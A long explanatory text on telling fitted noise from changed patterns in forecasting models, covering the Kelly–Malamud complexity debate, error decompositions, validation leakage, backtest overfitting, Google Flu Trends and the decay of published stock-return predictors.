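Kelly and Malamud reply to Buncic that averaging many small models makes a large one. If 1,000 models with two features each contribute equally to a forecast, the forecast depends on 2,000 features. Combining the forecasts first therefore doesn't compare simple models with complex ones, and Kelly and Malamud present the gain from combining as another virtue of complexity. This is a fair objection to Buncic's second change, but it doesn't address the missing constant. According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and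 Malamud defend leaving out the constant by arguing that the average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.007. Guo and colleagues respond that the regressions used returns divided by their recent volatility, and these scaled returns average 0.16 with a t-statistic of 5.

To rebut Nagel, Kelly and Malamud ran a placebo test in which they replaced the predictors with artificial ones that moved just as slowly but had constant volatility. The profit disappeared, which should not have happened if slow movement alone produced it. Nagel replies that the test also removed the changes in volatility that determine when the strategy invests less, and that the profit survives when those changes remain. Kelly and Malamud also object that Nagel designed the simple rule after seeing their results. Guo and colleagues avoid this objection by using the 12-month average, a benchmark that long predates the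 debate.

These criticisms do not refute the theorem of Kelly and colleagues, since nobody in the debate has shown that its conclusion fails when its assumptions hold. The theorem assumes that many features each carry a little signal and that the forecaster knows the best penalty. Kelly and colleagues' stock market results are much weaker evidence, because an average of recent returns performs about as well without learning anything from the 15 predictors.

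### Many stocks and sparse models

The evidence that models with more parameters than observations can forecast well is stronger when there is more data per month. Didisheim, Ke, Kelly and Malamud built a portfolio of many individual US stocks by applying random features to characteristics such as company size. Sharpe ratios were much higher with 360 months of training data than with 12. Nagel accepts this as a sign that the model captures real patterns, because a strategy that only followed recent returns would not benefit from older data. In the market-timing study, by contrast, the shortest training windows did best.

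Even when a model has more parameters than observations, the best model need not use all its features. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (Afsharhajari and Li, 2026) compared two ways of choosing among solutions that fit the training data exactly. The dense method chooses the minimum-norm solution, which spreads weight over every feature. The sparse method minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets most of them to zero. For example, if a single observation has inputs 1 and 2 and outcome 10, the dense method gives coefficients of 2 and 4, while the sparse method gives 0 and 5.

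One study trained on 180 months of data and increased the number of candidate features to 432 million, a complexity ratio of 2.4 million candidates per month. Its sparse method can choose at most 180 of them. With fewer candidates, the dense portfolio had the higher Sharpe ratio, but its performance levelled off while the sparse portfolio's mostly kept improving. At the largest size, the sparse portfolio led by 3.59 to 3.53 and had smaller errors in explaining the returns of other assets. The lead is small, but the change of order matters more because it came far beyond the complexity ratio of 1,000 at which Didisheim and colleagues had stopped. The very large candidate set helped by giving the sparse method more to choose from, and the final model had no more active parameters than observations.

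## How does fitting noise differ from fitting a pattern that later changes?

A network fits noise when it learns random variation in its training sample that would not recur in new data, even from the same period. It fits a temporary pattern when it learns a regularity that was real in the training period but later weakened, shifted or ended. The two problems can produce similar scores but need different remedies. For example, more data from the training period reduces fitted noise but can't correct for a pattern that has since ended.

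### Two terms in one error

Coqueret and Laguerre separate the two failures for linear regression by letting the coefficients differ between training and test. Suppose that the inputs are independent, each with a variance of 1, and that the model receives every input that matters. The noise has variance σ². The regression then misses the new signal for two reasons. Noise in the training data pushes its estimates away from the old coefficients, and the old coefficients are themselves different from the new ones. The training noise has nothing to do with the later change, so on average the two errors neither reinforce nor cancel each other, and their squares add up. With fewer parameters than observations, the error beyond the noise variance in large samples is

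σ² × c ÷ (1 − c) + D

where c is the complexity ratio and D is the sum of the squared differences between old and new coefficients. With 100 inputs, σ² = 1 and D = 0.5:

| Training observations | c | Fitted noise | Changed relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.5 | 0.611 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.5 | 0.553 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.510 |

Doubling the data from 1,000 to 2,000 observations halves the first term but doesn't change the second. With unlimited data from the old period, the regression would learn the old coefficients perfectly and still have an extra error of 0.5. Similarly, even with a century of coffee sales under the old rule, the shop's network would still have forecast 84, 88 and 92 after the subscription scheme began.

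Whether the old model is still worth using depends on how much of the old relation survives. Always forecasting the average adds an error equal to the variance of the new signal, so a perfectly learned old relation beats the average only if D is smaller than that variance. Suppose the old signal had a variance of 1 and every coefficient falls to 60% of its old value. Then D is 0.16 and the average adds an error of 0.36, so the old model is still better. If the coefficients fall to 40%, D is 0.36 and the average adds only 0.16, so the average is better. The two errors are equal when the coefficients fall to half their old values.

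When the parameters outnumber the observations, the change adds a middle term to the fitted noise and missed signal described earlier:

σ² ÷ (c − 1) + D ÷ c + S × (1 − 1/c)

Here S is the variance of the new signal. The minimum-norm solution learns only a share 1/c of the old relation, so only that share of the change does any harm. In the remaining directions the model has learned nothing and misses the whole signal. With S = 1 and the same D and σ²:

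| c | Fitted noise | Changed relation | Missed signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1.750 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.050 | 0.900 | 1.061 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.990 | 1.005 |

The change adds little to the largest model's test error, but only because its forecasts barely depend on the inputs. Always forecasting the average would give an error of 1. The second descent in test error therefore also occurs when the relation changes.

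A change in the coefficients can also reduce investment returns. Coqueret and Laguerre prove that, again with independent inputs, a strategy that invests in proportion to the forecast has an expected return proportional to the sum of each old coefficient times its new value. If every coefficient halves, so does the expected return. If the new coefficients are unrelated to the old, the expected return is zero, and if they reverse, the strategy loses money on average. In their calculations, the same kind of change barely lowered the Sharpe ratio when the signal was strong but lowered it much more when the signal was weak.

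### A mean that drifts

A relation can also change a little at a time. The simplest case is a series whose mean rises by δ at every step, with independent noise of variance σ² around it. A forecaster predicts the next value by averaging the last n values. The newest of these is one step behind the target and the oldest is n steps behind, so on average they are (n + 1) ÷ 2 steps behind. The forecast is therefore too low by δ(n + 1) ÷ 2. The noise in the n values adds a variance of σ² ÷ n. The expected error beyond the noise in the next value is

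σ² ÷ n + δ²(n + 1)² ÷ 4

With σ = 1 and δ = 0.02, so that the mean takes 50 steps to move by one standard deviation of the noise:

| Values averaged | From noise | From outdated values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.004 | 0.204 |
| 17 | 0.059 | 0.032 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1.020 | 1.030 |

An average of 5 values mostly follows noise. An average of 100 values has almost no noise left in it, but it describes the series as it was 50 steps ago, and the error from being out of date is larger than the noise. The best length satisfies n²(n + 1) = 2σ² ÷ δ², which gives about 17 here. If the mean moved half as fast, the best length would be 27, and if it didn't move at all, a longer average would always be better.

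A more complex model needs a longer window because it has more to estimate. If the estimation error at any given window length were ten times as large, as it roughly would be with ten coefficients instead of one, and the drift did the same damage, the best window would be about 37 and the extra error 0.41. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) study this conflict in US stock returns. Longer training windows improve complex models but bring in outdated economic conditions, while simpler models need less data and are less exposed to change. They conclude that forecasters must choose model complexity and window length together. A large network fits noise when trained on a short recent window, and may fit conditions that no longer exist when trained on the full history.

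### How the two failures respond

The table below compares how common steps affect each failure when the forecaster trains the model once, on data from the old period.

| Step | Fitted noise | Temporary pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Adding more old data | Lowers the error | Doesn't help, and hurts if the extra data are more outdated |
| Regularisation | Usually lowers the error | Helps if the pattern weakened, hurts if it strengthened |
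| Averaging several models | Lowers the error if the models differ | Leaves the error as it was |
| Validating on randomly chosen months | Reveals the problem | Misses the problem |
| Letting time pass | Error is high at once and stays level | Error is low at first, then climbs or jumps |

Regularisation is the least clear-cut of these. In the regression with c = 0.10, suppose that the old and new signals both have a variance of 1. A simple form of regularisation multiplies every estimated coefficient by the same number, s. If the relation hasn't changed, the best s is 0.90, and it lowers the extra error only from 0.111 to 0.100. If D is 0.5, the best s is 0.68, and it lowers the extra error from 0.611 to 0.494. So shrinkage can help more against a changed relation than against noise. But the right amount is hard to find, because data from the old period contain no trace of the change, and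 choosing s on validation data from that period would give 0.90. And if every coefficient had grown by half instead, shrinking by 10% would raise the extra error from 0.361 to 0.450.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *DeepBooTS* that the average of several models has the same bias as a single model and no more variance. If L models each have the same variance and their errors have correlation r, averaging multiplies the variance by (1 + (L − 1)r) ÷ L. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 reduce a noise term of 0.111 to 0.061. The correlation is rarely close to zero, because models trained on the same record fit much of the same noise. The error from the changed relation stays at 0.5 however many models the forecaster averages, because they all learned the same old coefficients.

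Random validation months come from the same period as the training months. In the regression example, the error on such months would be 1.111 whether or not the relation later changed. On later months, the error would be 1.111 without a change and 1.611 with one. If the windows overlap, random validation can also miss fitted noise. A randomly chosen validation window shares most of its values with windows in the training set, so a network that has memorised those values can still have a low validation error.

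Suppose a forecaster averages 17 values from a series with a drifting mean and never updates the result. The extra error is 0.091 one step later, 0.188 after ten steps and 1.40 after fifty. If the mean stayed still, the extra error would be 0.059 at every step. Fitted noise makes forecasts worse from the start, while a temporary pattern may give good forecasts for months.

The length of the disturbance also matters. Distribution shift affects whole segments of a series. *Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* distinguishes it from single time steps, or small groups of them, that a model can't reliably learn even when the series as a whole is stable. For a model without the festival calendar, the coffee shop's festival month is one such time step, and a network that learned to expect the jump would have fitted noise.

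### Predictable change is not drift

Many series change constantly in ways that a model can learn. Suppose an office building uses 100 units of electricity on weekdays and 40 on weekend days. A day of 100 is followed by another day of 100 four times a week, and by a day of 40 once, after Friday. If a model receives only the previous day's use, its best forecast after a day of 100 is 88, with a mean squared error of 576. The relation between one day's use and the next seems to break down every Friday. Adding the day of the week as an input reduces the error to zero with one fixed rule.

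Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026), in *Black-Mamba*, call a change "explained" if the model's inputs already reveal the current conditions, in which case the model needs no updating. They use "drift" only for change that remains once the model has used all the available information. By their diagnostics, only two of eight common benchmark datasets, exchange rates and road traffic, contain material drift. Updating the model during the test period made almost no difference to its average error on most of the real datasets, but it helped a great deal on artificial series with built-in drift.

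The drifting mean passes this test too, if the forecaster notices that it rises by the same amount every step. Fitting a straight line through the last 100 values and extending it one step gives an extra error of 0.041, less than half that of the best average. Older values don't become outdated, because the line models the rise. But this works only while the mean keeps rising at the same rate. With 17 values, the line does far worse than the average, with an extra error of 0.257, because fitting it requires estimating a slope as well as a level.

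Missing inputs can therefore look like drift. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* gives the example of influenza-like illness, which can break out after either extreme cold in winter or heat waves in summer. A model that receives only past temperatures may find a link that appears and disappears. The paper argues that adding future values of such outside variables would make the relation more stable, since they also affect the outcome. But forecasters usually don't have these values and must predict them too.

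Even a regular cycle is predictable only if the record contains enough of it. The ETTh1 training data contain only one winter, so the next winter may differ from what a network learned from them, as if the underlying relation had changed. With ten years of readings, the same difference would be part of an ordinary seasonal pattern.

Some changes recur without a timetable. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, models a world that alternates between calm and crisis, each with its own fixed behaviour. The gap between future and training error is then exactly

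(future share of crisis − training share of crisis) × (error in crisis − error in calm)

Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time in calm periods and 50% of the time in crises, and crises make up 5% of the training data but 30% of the future. Its error rate rises from 12% to 22%, although neither kind of period has changed. Poudel tested a penalty based on this formula on 25 years of data from stock indices around the world. The penalty tracked the real gap well, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but only when Poudel used the share of crisis periods that later occurred. Estimates made beforehand were unreliable because they required forecasting when crises would arrive.

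### When papers call overfitting "drift"

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) defines overfitting as fitting the noise in a finite sample, which shows up as large variance. It warns that treating the difference between test and training error as the true generalisation gap can hide distribution shift. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* notes that a widely cited 2014 survey by Gama and colleagues uses "concept drift" both for changes in the inputs and for changes in the relation between inputs and target. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* lists seasonal fluctuations among the causes of covariate shift, whereas Soriano and colleagues would treat most of them as explained.

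*DeepBooTS* treats the two failures as one. Liang and colleagues recorded the training and validation errors of six forecasting networks on road traffic data. Training error kept falling while validation error rose early, which they took as evidence of concept drift. They named high model complexity as the main cause, because a network with many parameters can memorise noise. That explains fitting noise but not concept drift, since the number of parameters in a network has no effect on how drivers behave.

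*Minusformer* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author and essentially the same design, showed the same kind of curves, also on road traffic data, but called the problem severe overfitting. Both designs build the forecast from blocks that each correct the errors of the previous ones. Both papers state the same bound on the variance of the forecasts, which *Minusformer* presents as a remedy for overfitting and the later paper presents as a remedy for concept drift. With 336-step windows, the two papers report identical average mean squared errors on all six groups of datasets.

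The theory in *DeepBooTS* doesn't cover concept drift either. It begins with a true relation f₀ that changes to f_t, and Theorem 2 states that an ensemble, a weighted average of several models, has a lower error than one model after the shift. But the proof assumes that the true relation stays the same and only the variance of the inputs grows, which is covariate shift. If the relation had changed, the gap between f₀ and f_t would appear in the error as bias, and by the paper's Theorem 1, averaging doesn't change bias.

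Liang and colleagues report that iTransformer overfitted seriously when they doubled its depth from four blocks to eight, while their own network still did well with sixteen. Their network's forecasts also varied the least when they changed the settings and added noise. These results are good reasons to expect the network to fit less noise, but not to expect better forecasts after customers or drivers change their habits.

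Rising validation error doesn't prove overfitting. Suppose that a series follows one input with a coefficient of 1 during training and 0.5 afterwards, with no noise. As training moves the model's coefficient from 0 towards 1, the training error falls steadily. The error on later data falls to zero as the coefficient reaches 0.5, then rises back towards its starting value. Textbooks use this curve to illustrate overfitting, but here the model has fitted no noise. Early stopping helps whether a model is fitting noise or a pattern that later changes, so you can't identify the cause from its success.

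### When one short series cannot settle the question

For a linear regression, a forecaster can estimate how much error the noise should cause. With 100 inputs, 1,000 observations and a noise variance of 1, the expected test error is about 1.11, so a test error of 1.61 leaves about 0.5 that noise doesn't account for. This comparison requires a good estimate of the noise variance and a long test period. Deep networks have no equally simple formula, because the number of parameters doesn't determine how much noise a network fits.

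A weak pattern may end before anyone could have established that it existed. Suppose an input explains 1% of a series' variance for ten years, which is a correlation of 0.1, and then stops working. Over 120 months, a worthless input's correlation would typically differ from zero by about 0.09 through chance, so the real pattern has an expected t-statistic of only 1.1. Reaching an expected value of 2 would take about 400 months, or 33 years. Because the pattern lasted only ten years and no more data from that period can be collected, a forecaster who sees the input fail in year eleven can't say whether it was ever real.

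Strong patterns don't have this problem. The coffee shop's rule has a long-run correlation of −0.8 between one month and the next, so 20 months would normally be enough to establish it (the expected t-statistic is nearly 6 in magnitude). If the slope then reversed, the shopkeeper could be confident that the pattern had changed.

The stock market is much closer to the weak case, which limits what Coqueret and Laguerre can show with real data. They regressed monthly US market returns on standard predictors over rolling 15-year windows and searched the coefficients for break points. The strongest break was in December 1982, followed by November 1963 and January 2002, and they take these breaks as support for assuming that the relation changes. But the standard error of a coefficient estimated from 180 months is about 0.075 when both variables have a variance of 1. If the true coefficient were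 always 0.1, estimates from two separate 15-year periods would typically differ by about 0.105 through noise alone, which is as large as the coefficient itself. Neighbouring windows also share 179 of their 180 months, so the estimates move slowly and can stay high or low for years without any real change in the relation. Many more breaks also appeared when they allowed shorter segments between breaks.

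Coqueret and Laguerre's trading results are open to the same doubt. They repeated the strategy of Kelly and colleagues with 600 random features and 12-month training windows. With the original settings and a small penalty, it earned an average of 7.24% a month in 2005–2019 but only 0.52% a month in 1975–1989. An analyst in 1974 who chose the best setting from past results would have expected about 5% a month and received less than 1%. But they also point out that the strategy's volatility was over 100% a year. At 120% a year, which their average return and Sharpe ratio imply, a 15-year average has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points a month. If volatility was similar in both periods, the difference between them is about 1.8 standard errors, and these two periods were picked from six because they differ so much. The results are consistent with a changing relation, but also with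 an unreliable strategy that had one lucky period and one poor one.

To measure the effect of drift more directly, Coqueret and Laguerre built artificial returns from the model's own estimated coefficients, so that the relation between features and returns didn't change between training and use. The strategy then earned much more. However, the artificial returns are an exact function of the features with no random part, rescaled to the volatility of real returns. The experiment therefore removed the noise along with the drift, and it can't show how much of the improvement came from removing each.

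In some cases no method could succeed. Soriano and colleagues split the change in a relationship into a part that past data could predict and a part that is pure chance. They argue that nobody can reliably distinguish drift from noise unless the predictable part adds up to more than the chance part over the period that matters. Poudel proves a stricter limit for a record that contains only calm periods. Two worlds can produce the same training data and then behave differently in a crisis, so any method must do badly in at least one of them, however long the calm record is. The limit weakens only as the record starts to include crises.

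Other series can provide new data from the same period, which a single series cannot. If the weak input had worked equally well for 50 unrelated shops, the same ten years would contain 6,000 observations and the expected t-statistic would be 7.7. A chance pattern in one shop's sales would not appear in the other 49, while a real pattern that later ended would appear in most of them and then disappear. In practice, shops in the same town share weather, holidays and chance events, so 50 of them may provide only a little more information than one.

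## How can you tell which of the two happened?

You can tell whether a model fitted noise or learned a pattern that later changed by comparing its error on new data from the training period with its error on later data. New data from the training period follow the same pattern as the training data but contain different noise, so a high error there suggests that the model fitted noise. Later data also reflect any change in the pattern, so if the error is high only there, the pattern has probably changed.

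### The procedure

1. Score the model on its training data.
2. Score it on data from the same period that played no part in training. These can be whole blocks of time or whole entities, such as shops or customers.
3. Score it on the period just after training.
4. Score it on later periods, one at a time.
5. Retrain it on recent data, then score the old and the retrained model on the same later period.

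You can score a simple baseline on the same data at every step. You can also score windows outside the training range separately, because errors there may come from extrapolation.

Take again a linear regression with 100 inputs and a noise variance of 1. Suppose that the signal also has a variance of 1 in every period, so always forecasting the average has an error of 2.00. The table shows three invented cases:

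- **Fitted noise:** the model has 200 training observations, and the relation never changes.
- **Changed pattern:** the model has 2,000 training observations. The sum of squared differences between old and new coefficients is 0.25 just after training and 1 later.
- **Both:** the model has 200 training observations, and the relation changes by the same amounts.

For retraining, the forecaster has 200, 1,000 and 200 recent observations respectively, all from after the last change.

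| Data scored | Fitted noise | Changed pattern | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Held-out data from the same period | 2.01 | 1.05 | 2.01 |
| Period just after training | 2.01 | 1.30 | 2.26 |
| Later period | 2.01 | 2.05 | 3.01 |
| Later period, retrained on recent data only | 2.01 | 1.11 | 2.01 |
| Later period, retrained on old and recent data | 1.33 | 1.49 | 1.67 |

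In the later period, the model that fitted noise and the model whose pattern changed have almost equal errors, and both do slightly worse than the average. You can tell them apart by the gap between training error and held-out error, which is 1.51 for the first and 0.10 for the second. Only 1.01 of the 1.51 makes forecasts worse, because the rest comes from a training error below the noise variance.

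The gap between the held-out error and the later error measures the change. It is zero for fitted noise and 1.00 for the changed pattern. The period just after training shows when the change began. Held-out data from the training period could not have revealed the change.

Retraining gives further evidence, especially if the forecaster does it both with and without the old data. Including the old data lowers the error of the model that fitted noise from 2.01 to 1.33, and raises the error of the model whose pattern changed from 1.11 to 1.49. But old data can help even when the pattern has changed. They do in the column for both failures, because 200 recent observations are too few to estimate 100 coefficients. So if retraining on a short recent window doesn't help, the pattern may still have changed.

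A later period can also simply be harder to predict. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed fraud detection models over four periods, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards catching frauds without raising false alarms. The original model's score fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The best retrained model reached 0.22 in the last period, so retraining recovered less than a third of the loss. Fraud also fell from 3.49% to 3.13% of cases between the second and third periods, which lowers the F1 score even if fraudsters behave as before. This is why the old and retrained models need to be tested on the same period.

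A forecaster can try recalibrating a model before retraining it, which adjusts the level or threshold of its output but leaves the learned relation alone. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) tested this on a model trained on 2015 data to detect faults in a water treatment testbed. The model raised far more false alarms in later years. Recalibrating it with 2017 data didn't fix this, but retraining did, which the paper takes as indirect evidence of concept drift.

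In real data, nobody knows the true date of a change. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug et al., 2022) points out that without this date, a shift in performance could come from drift, noisy data, an unstable model or chance. Testing on several later periods makes chance a less likely explanation.

### Held-out data that leak the answer

Overlapping windows can make held-out data useless. Suppose a forecaster cuts an hourly series of pure noise into windows that start one hour apart, each with a 24-hour horizon, and sets aside a random tenth of them for validation. For 99% of the validation windows, at least one of the two neighbouring windows is in the training set, and it shares 23 of the 24 values to be predicted. A model that finds this training window and copies the shared values would explain about 96% of the variance in the validation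 data but none in later data.

To prevent this, the forecaster has to hold out whole blocks and leave a gap around them. Windows share no values if they start at least one lookback plus one horizon apart, which is 192 hours for a lookback of 168 and a horizon of 24. The gap may have to be longer when conditions change slowly, such as during a week of unusual weather.

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, measured how much a random split can overstate a model's performance. They trained recurrent networks to locate a person in a mine from a smartphone's magnetic field readings. Each window held 700 readings, so windows one reading apart shared 99.86% of their values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the networks scored 0.14 higher with a random split than when tested on phones absent from training, and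 0.41 higher than when tested on people absent from training.

Platte and colleagues also tested the unchanged networks 34 months later. In 95% of 299 repeated trainings, precision was at least 0.39, which is 16.5 times what guessing would give. Some of the decline from the original scores came from how the researchers recorded the correct answers, because the markers that divided the mine into sections were gone and they could only approximately reconstruct the positions. The phone and the person were also new, so the test can't show how much of the decline came from time alone.

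Held-out entities can also leak information if they share events with the training data. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) predicts how soon programmers will delete lines of code, and measures how often a model ranks two lines in the right order (guessing gives 0.5). The score was 0.83 when the test set consisted of different files, about 0.75 when it consisted of different commits (sets of changes saved together), and 0.72 on later data. Lines from one commit tend to survive or be deleted together, and the split by file put such lines in both the training and test sets. A forecaster predicting sales for many shops should hold out whole towns for the same reason, because a street festival affects every shop nearby. The paper also recommends testing from several cutoff dates and reporting the spread of the scores.

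*Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (Albelali and Ahmed, 2025) compares windows cut before splitting the data, which can leak test values into training, with windows cut afterwards. The model was a small recurrent network trained on 1,462 daily temperatures. With ten-fold cross-validation, which holds out each tenth of the data in turn, cutting the windows first made the error look up to 20.5% lower (2.30 against 2.89 degrees). With a single split in time order, the difference was mostly under 5%. Overlap between training and test windows probably doesn't explain the whole 20.5%. The ten folds were unbroken blocks of about 146 days and the windows were at most ten days long, so only about a sixth of the windows in each block could share values with the training data. Even perfect forecasts for those windows would normally lower the squared error by about a sixth, but it fell by 37%.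 The two versions probably also differed in some other way, perhaps in how much data they trained on.

Data leakage can also change which model looks best. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) cites a study of a ship's fuel use, recorded every second, in which splitting the data randomly could change how the models ranked.

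### Testing too often on the same period

A later period is no longer a fair test once a forecaster has used it to choose between models. Suppose 20 versions of a network are equally good, and chance alone makes their test errors differ with a standard deviation of 0.02. The version with the lowest test error will, on average, look about 0.037 better than it is.

In finance, researchers call a simulation of a trading strategy on past data a backtest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good the best of N worthless strategies will look. If the strategies are independent and the backtest covers y years, the expected highest yearly Sharpe ratio is about

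[0.423 × Z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Z(1 − 1/(Ne))] ÷ √y

where Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, and e is 2.718.

| Worthless strategies tried | 1 year of data | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 |

With five years of data, 45 attempts are enough to produce a Sharpe ratio of 1 even if none of the strategies has any predictive power. Holding out a test period doesn't solve this if the researcher keeps reusing it, and readers can't correct for the repeated attempts unless they know how many there were.

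AI agents can now make such attempts very quickly. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) built a system in which language models search for trading strategies while a ledger records every strategy they test. The hurdle for the best strategy rises with the number tested. In searches of up to 100 candidates, the system rejected every strategy the agents found but accepted simple portfolios that just hold the market. Gencay also planted a strategy that used future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed every statistical test for overfitting, because those tests correct for luck and its returns came from the leaked prices. Forecasters therefore have to check for leaks separately. The safest test uses outcomes that don't exist yet when the model makes its forecast, as live benchmarks do.

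### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends failed in both ways. Google launched the forecasting system in November 2008, using each week's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) arrived one to two weeks later.

Google's researchers compared each of 50 million common search terms with the official flu record, which had 128 weeks in each of nine regions, or 1,152 data points. They kept the 45 terms that worked best. With so many candidates, some will match by accident. If the 128 weeks in one region were independent, the best of 50 million unrelated terms would have a correlation of about 0.46 with flu. But flu rises and falls slowly, so nearby weeks are not independent. If the effective sample size were only 30, the best correlation would be about 0.79.

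The researchers favoured search terms that matched flu in all nine regions, which removes many accidental matches but not terms that rise every winter. Searches about high school basketball were among the top 100 but not the final 45. Strictly speaking, the basketball match isn't fitted noise, because basketball and flu would coincide again next winter, and the match would fail only when flu arrived at another time of year.

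The researchers chose the model's terms using held-out weeks from the training years, then tested the finished model on the 2007–08 season, where its average correlation with the official figures was 0.97. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) recall in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that similar scores on a held-out season had suggested the model wasn't overfitting. But the model had only been trained and tested on seasons of ordinary winter flu.

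In spring 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, began to spread. That September, Google replaced the model with one whose training data included the first months of the pandemic. Cook and colleagues compared the two models:

| Period | Correlation, original | Correlation, updated | Error, original | Error, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2003 to March 2009 | 0.906 | 0.942 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| March to August 2009 | 0.290 | 0.945 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
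| August to December 2009 | 0.916 | 0.985 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

(Errors are root mean squared errors, in percentage points of doctor visits.)

The updated model's 0.945 is a training score, so it is weak evidence of how well the model predicts. The last row is a better test, because most of those weeks came after the updated model's training data ended, and its error was less than a third of the original's. Almost half of the original model's search volume came from terms about complications, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and during the pandemic people searched for these less than the amount of flu would have suggested. Searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the official figures. Retraining helped, as it should when a pattern has changed, but Google also gave the updated model a larger pool of terms to choose from, which may explain some of the improvement.

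The updated model later failed too. From 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 they were more than double the official figures. Its mean absolute error over the period was 0.486. A model that used only older official figures and the time of year had an error of 0.311, and adding Google's estimates to that model reduced the error to 0.232.

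Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that most earlier studies exaggerated the failure by ignoring delays in the official data. The CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports come in, so they compared Google's estimates with the first official release. The table gives mean squared errors against the final figures:

| Season | Google Flu Trends | First official release |
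|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 0.274 | 0.191 |
| 2010–11 | 0.545 | 0.181 |
| 2011–12 | 0.353 | 0.158 |
| 2012–13 | 5.847 | 0.175 |
| 2013–14 (new model) | 0.290 | 0.083 |
| 2014–15 (new model) | 0.338 | 0.119 |

The first release was more accurate in every season, though it came out six days after the week ended, while Google's estimate was ready at once. The 2009 model's error was moderate for three seasons and then became more than ten times as large. The error fell back after Google revised the model in August 2013. Fitted noise doesn't explain this pattern, because it would have made the 2009 model bad from the start.

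Google had changed its search engine in the meantime. In June 2011 it began to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses for searches on symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could increase flu searches even if flu itself did not increase. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. Alarming news coverage of the 2012–13 season may have contributed, but it can't explain two years of high estimates. This evidence is circumstantial, since nobody could rerun those years with the old search engine.

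The searches still contained useful information about flu. Kandula and Shaman corrected each estimate using the official and Google figures from the previous three weeks, which cut the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the first official release. Kou's *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* also combined searches with past flu figures and beat the last version of Google's model. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) found in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* that repeating the most recent official figure was more accurate than Google Flu Trends, so a comparison with this simple baseline would have exposed the problem early. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

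### Stock predictors after publication

Stock market research offers many more cases, because finance journals have published hundreds of variables that seemed to predict which stocks would do well. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 of them from 80 studies. For each predictor they simulated buying the fifth of stocks it rated best and betting against the fifth it rated worst, then compared three periods:

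| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's data | 323 months | 0.582% | – |
| After the data ended, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated falls differ slightly from the falls in the simple averages (31% and 55%) because they come from a regression that compares each predictor with itself.

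Data mining here means trying many variables and publishing the ones that happened to work, which is a way of fitting noise. Returns that came from luck should disappear as soon as the original data end, so the 26% fall includes the whole effect of luck. Some of the fall may instead come from investors who learned of the predictors from drafts or talks before publication and reduced the returns by trading on them. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as the most that data mining could explain on average.

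McLean and Pontiff estimate that traders who learned about the predictors from publication caused the remaining 32 percentage points of the fall (58 minus 26). If luck accounts for less than 26 points, traders account for more than 32. But the 32 points also include the effect of anything else that changed around the time of publication. For example, trading became cheaper over these decades, which could have weakened the predictors even without publication. When McLean and Pontiff removed everything that affected all predictors in the same month, the falls became 31% and 53%, which leaves only 22 points for publication.

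Other results support the idea that traders caused part of the fall. After publication, returns stayed higher for predictors that relied on stocks that are risky or expensive to trade, and the effect of luck should not depend on trading costs. A predictor's returns also moved more closely with those of other published predictors and less closely with those of predictors not yet published. Returns in the first year after the original data ended were about the same as before, whereas returns due to luck should have vanished at once, though a single year is weak evidence.

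Linnainmaa and Roberts (2017), in *The History of the Cross Section of Stock Returns*, used company accounts going back to 1918 to test 36 predictors on data from before the original studies, when no trader could have read about them. In this earlier period, which was typically 37 years long, 28 of the 36 had no significant average return. Moving the start of the original sample slightly also cut returns by 50% to 75%. They conclude that most of these predictors were products of data mining, which gives luck a much larger role than McLean and Pontiff's estimate of 26% implies. Some patterns may still have been real but begun later, although they would have had to start close to the first year of each study's data.

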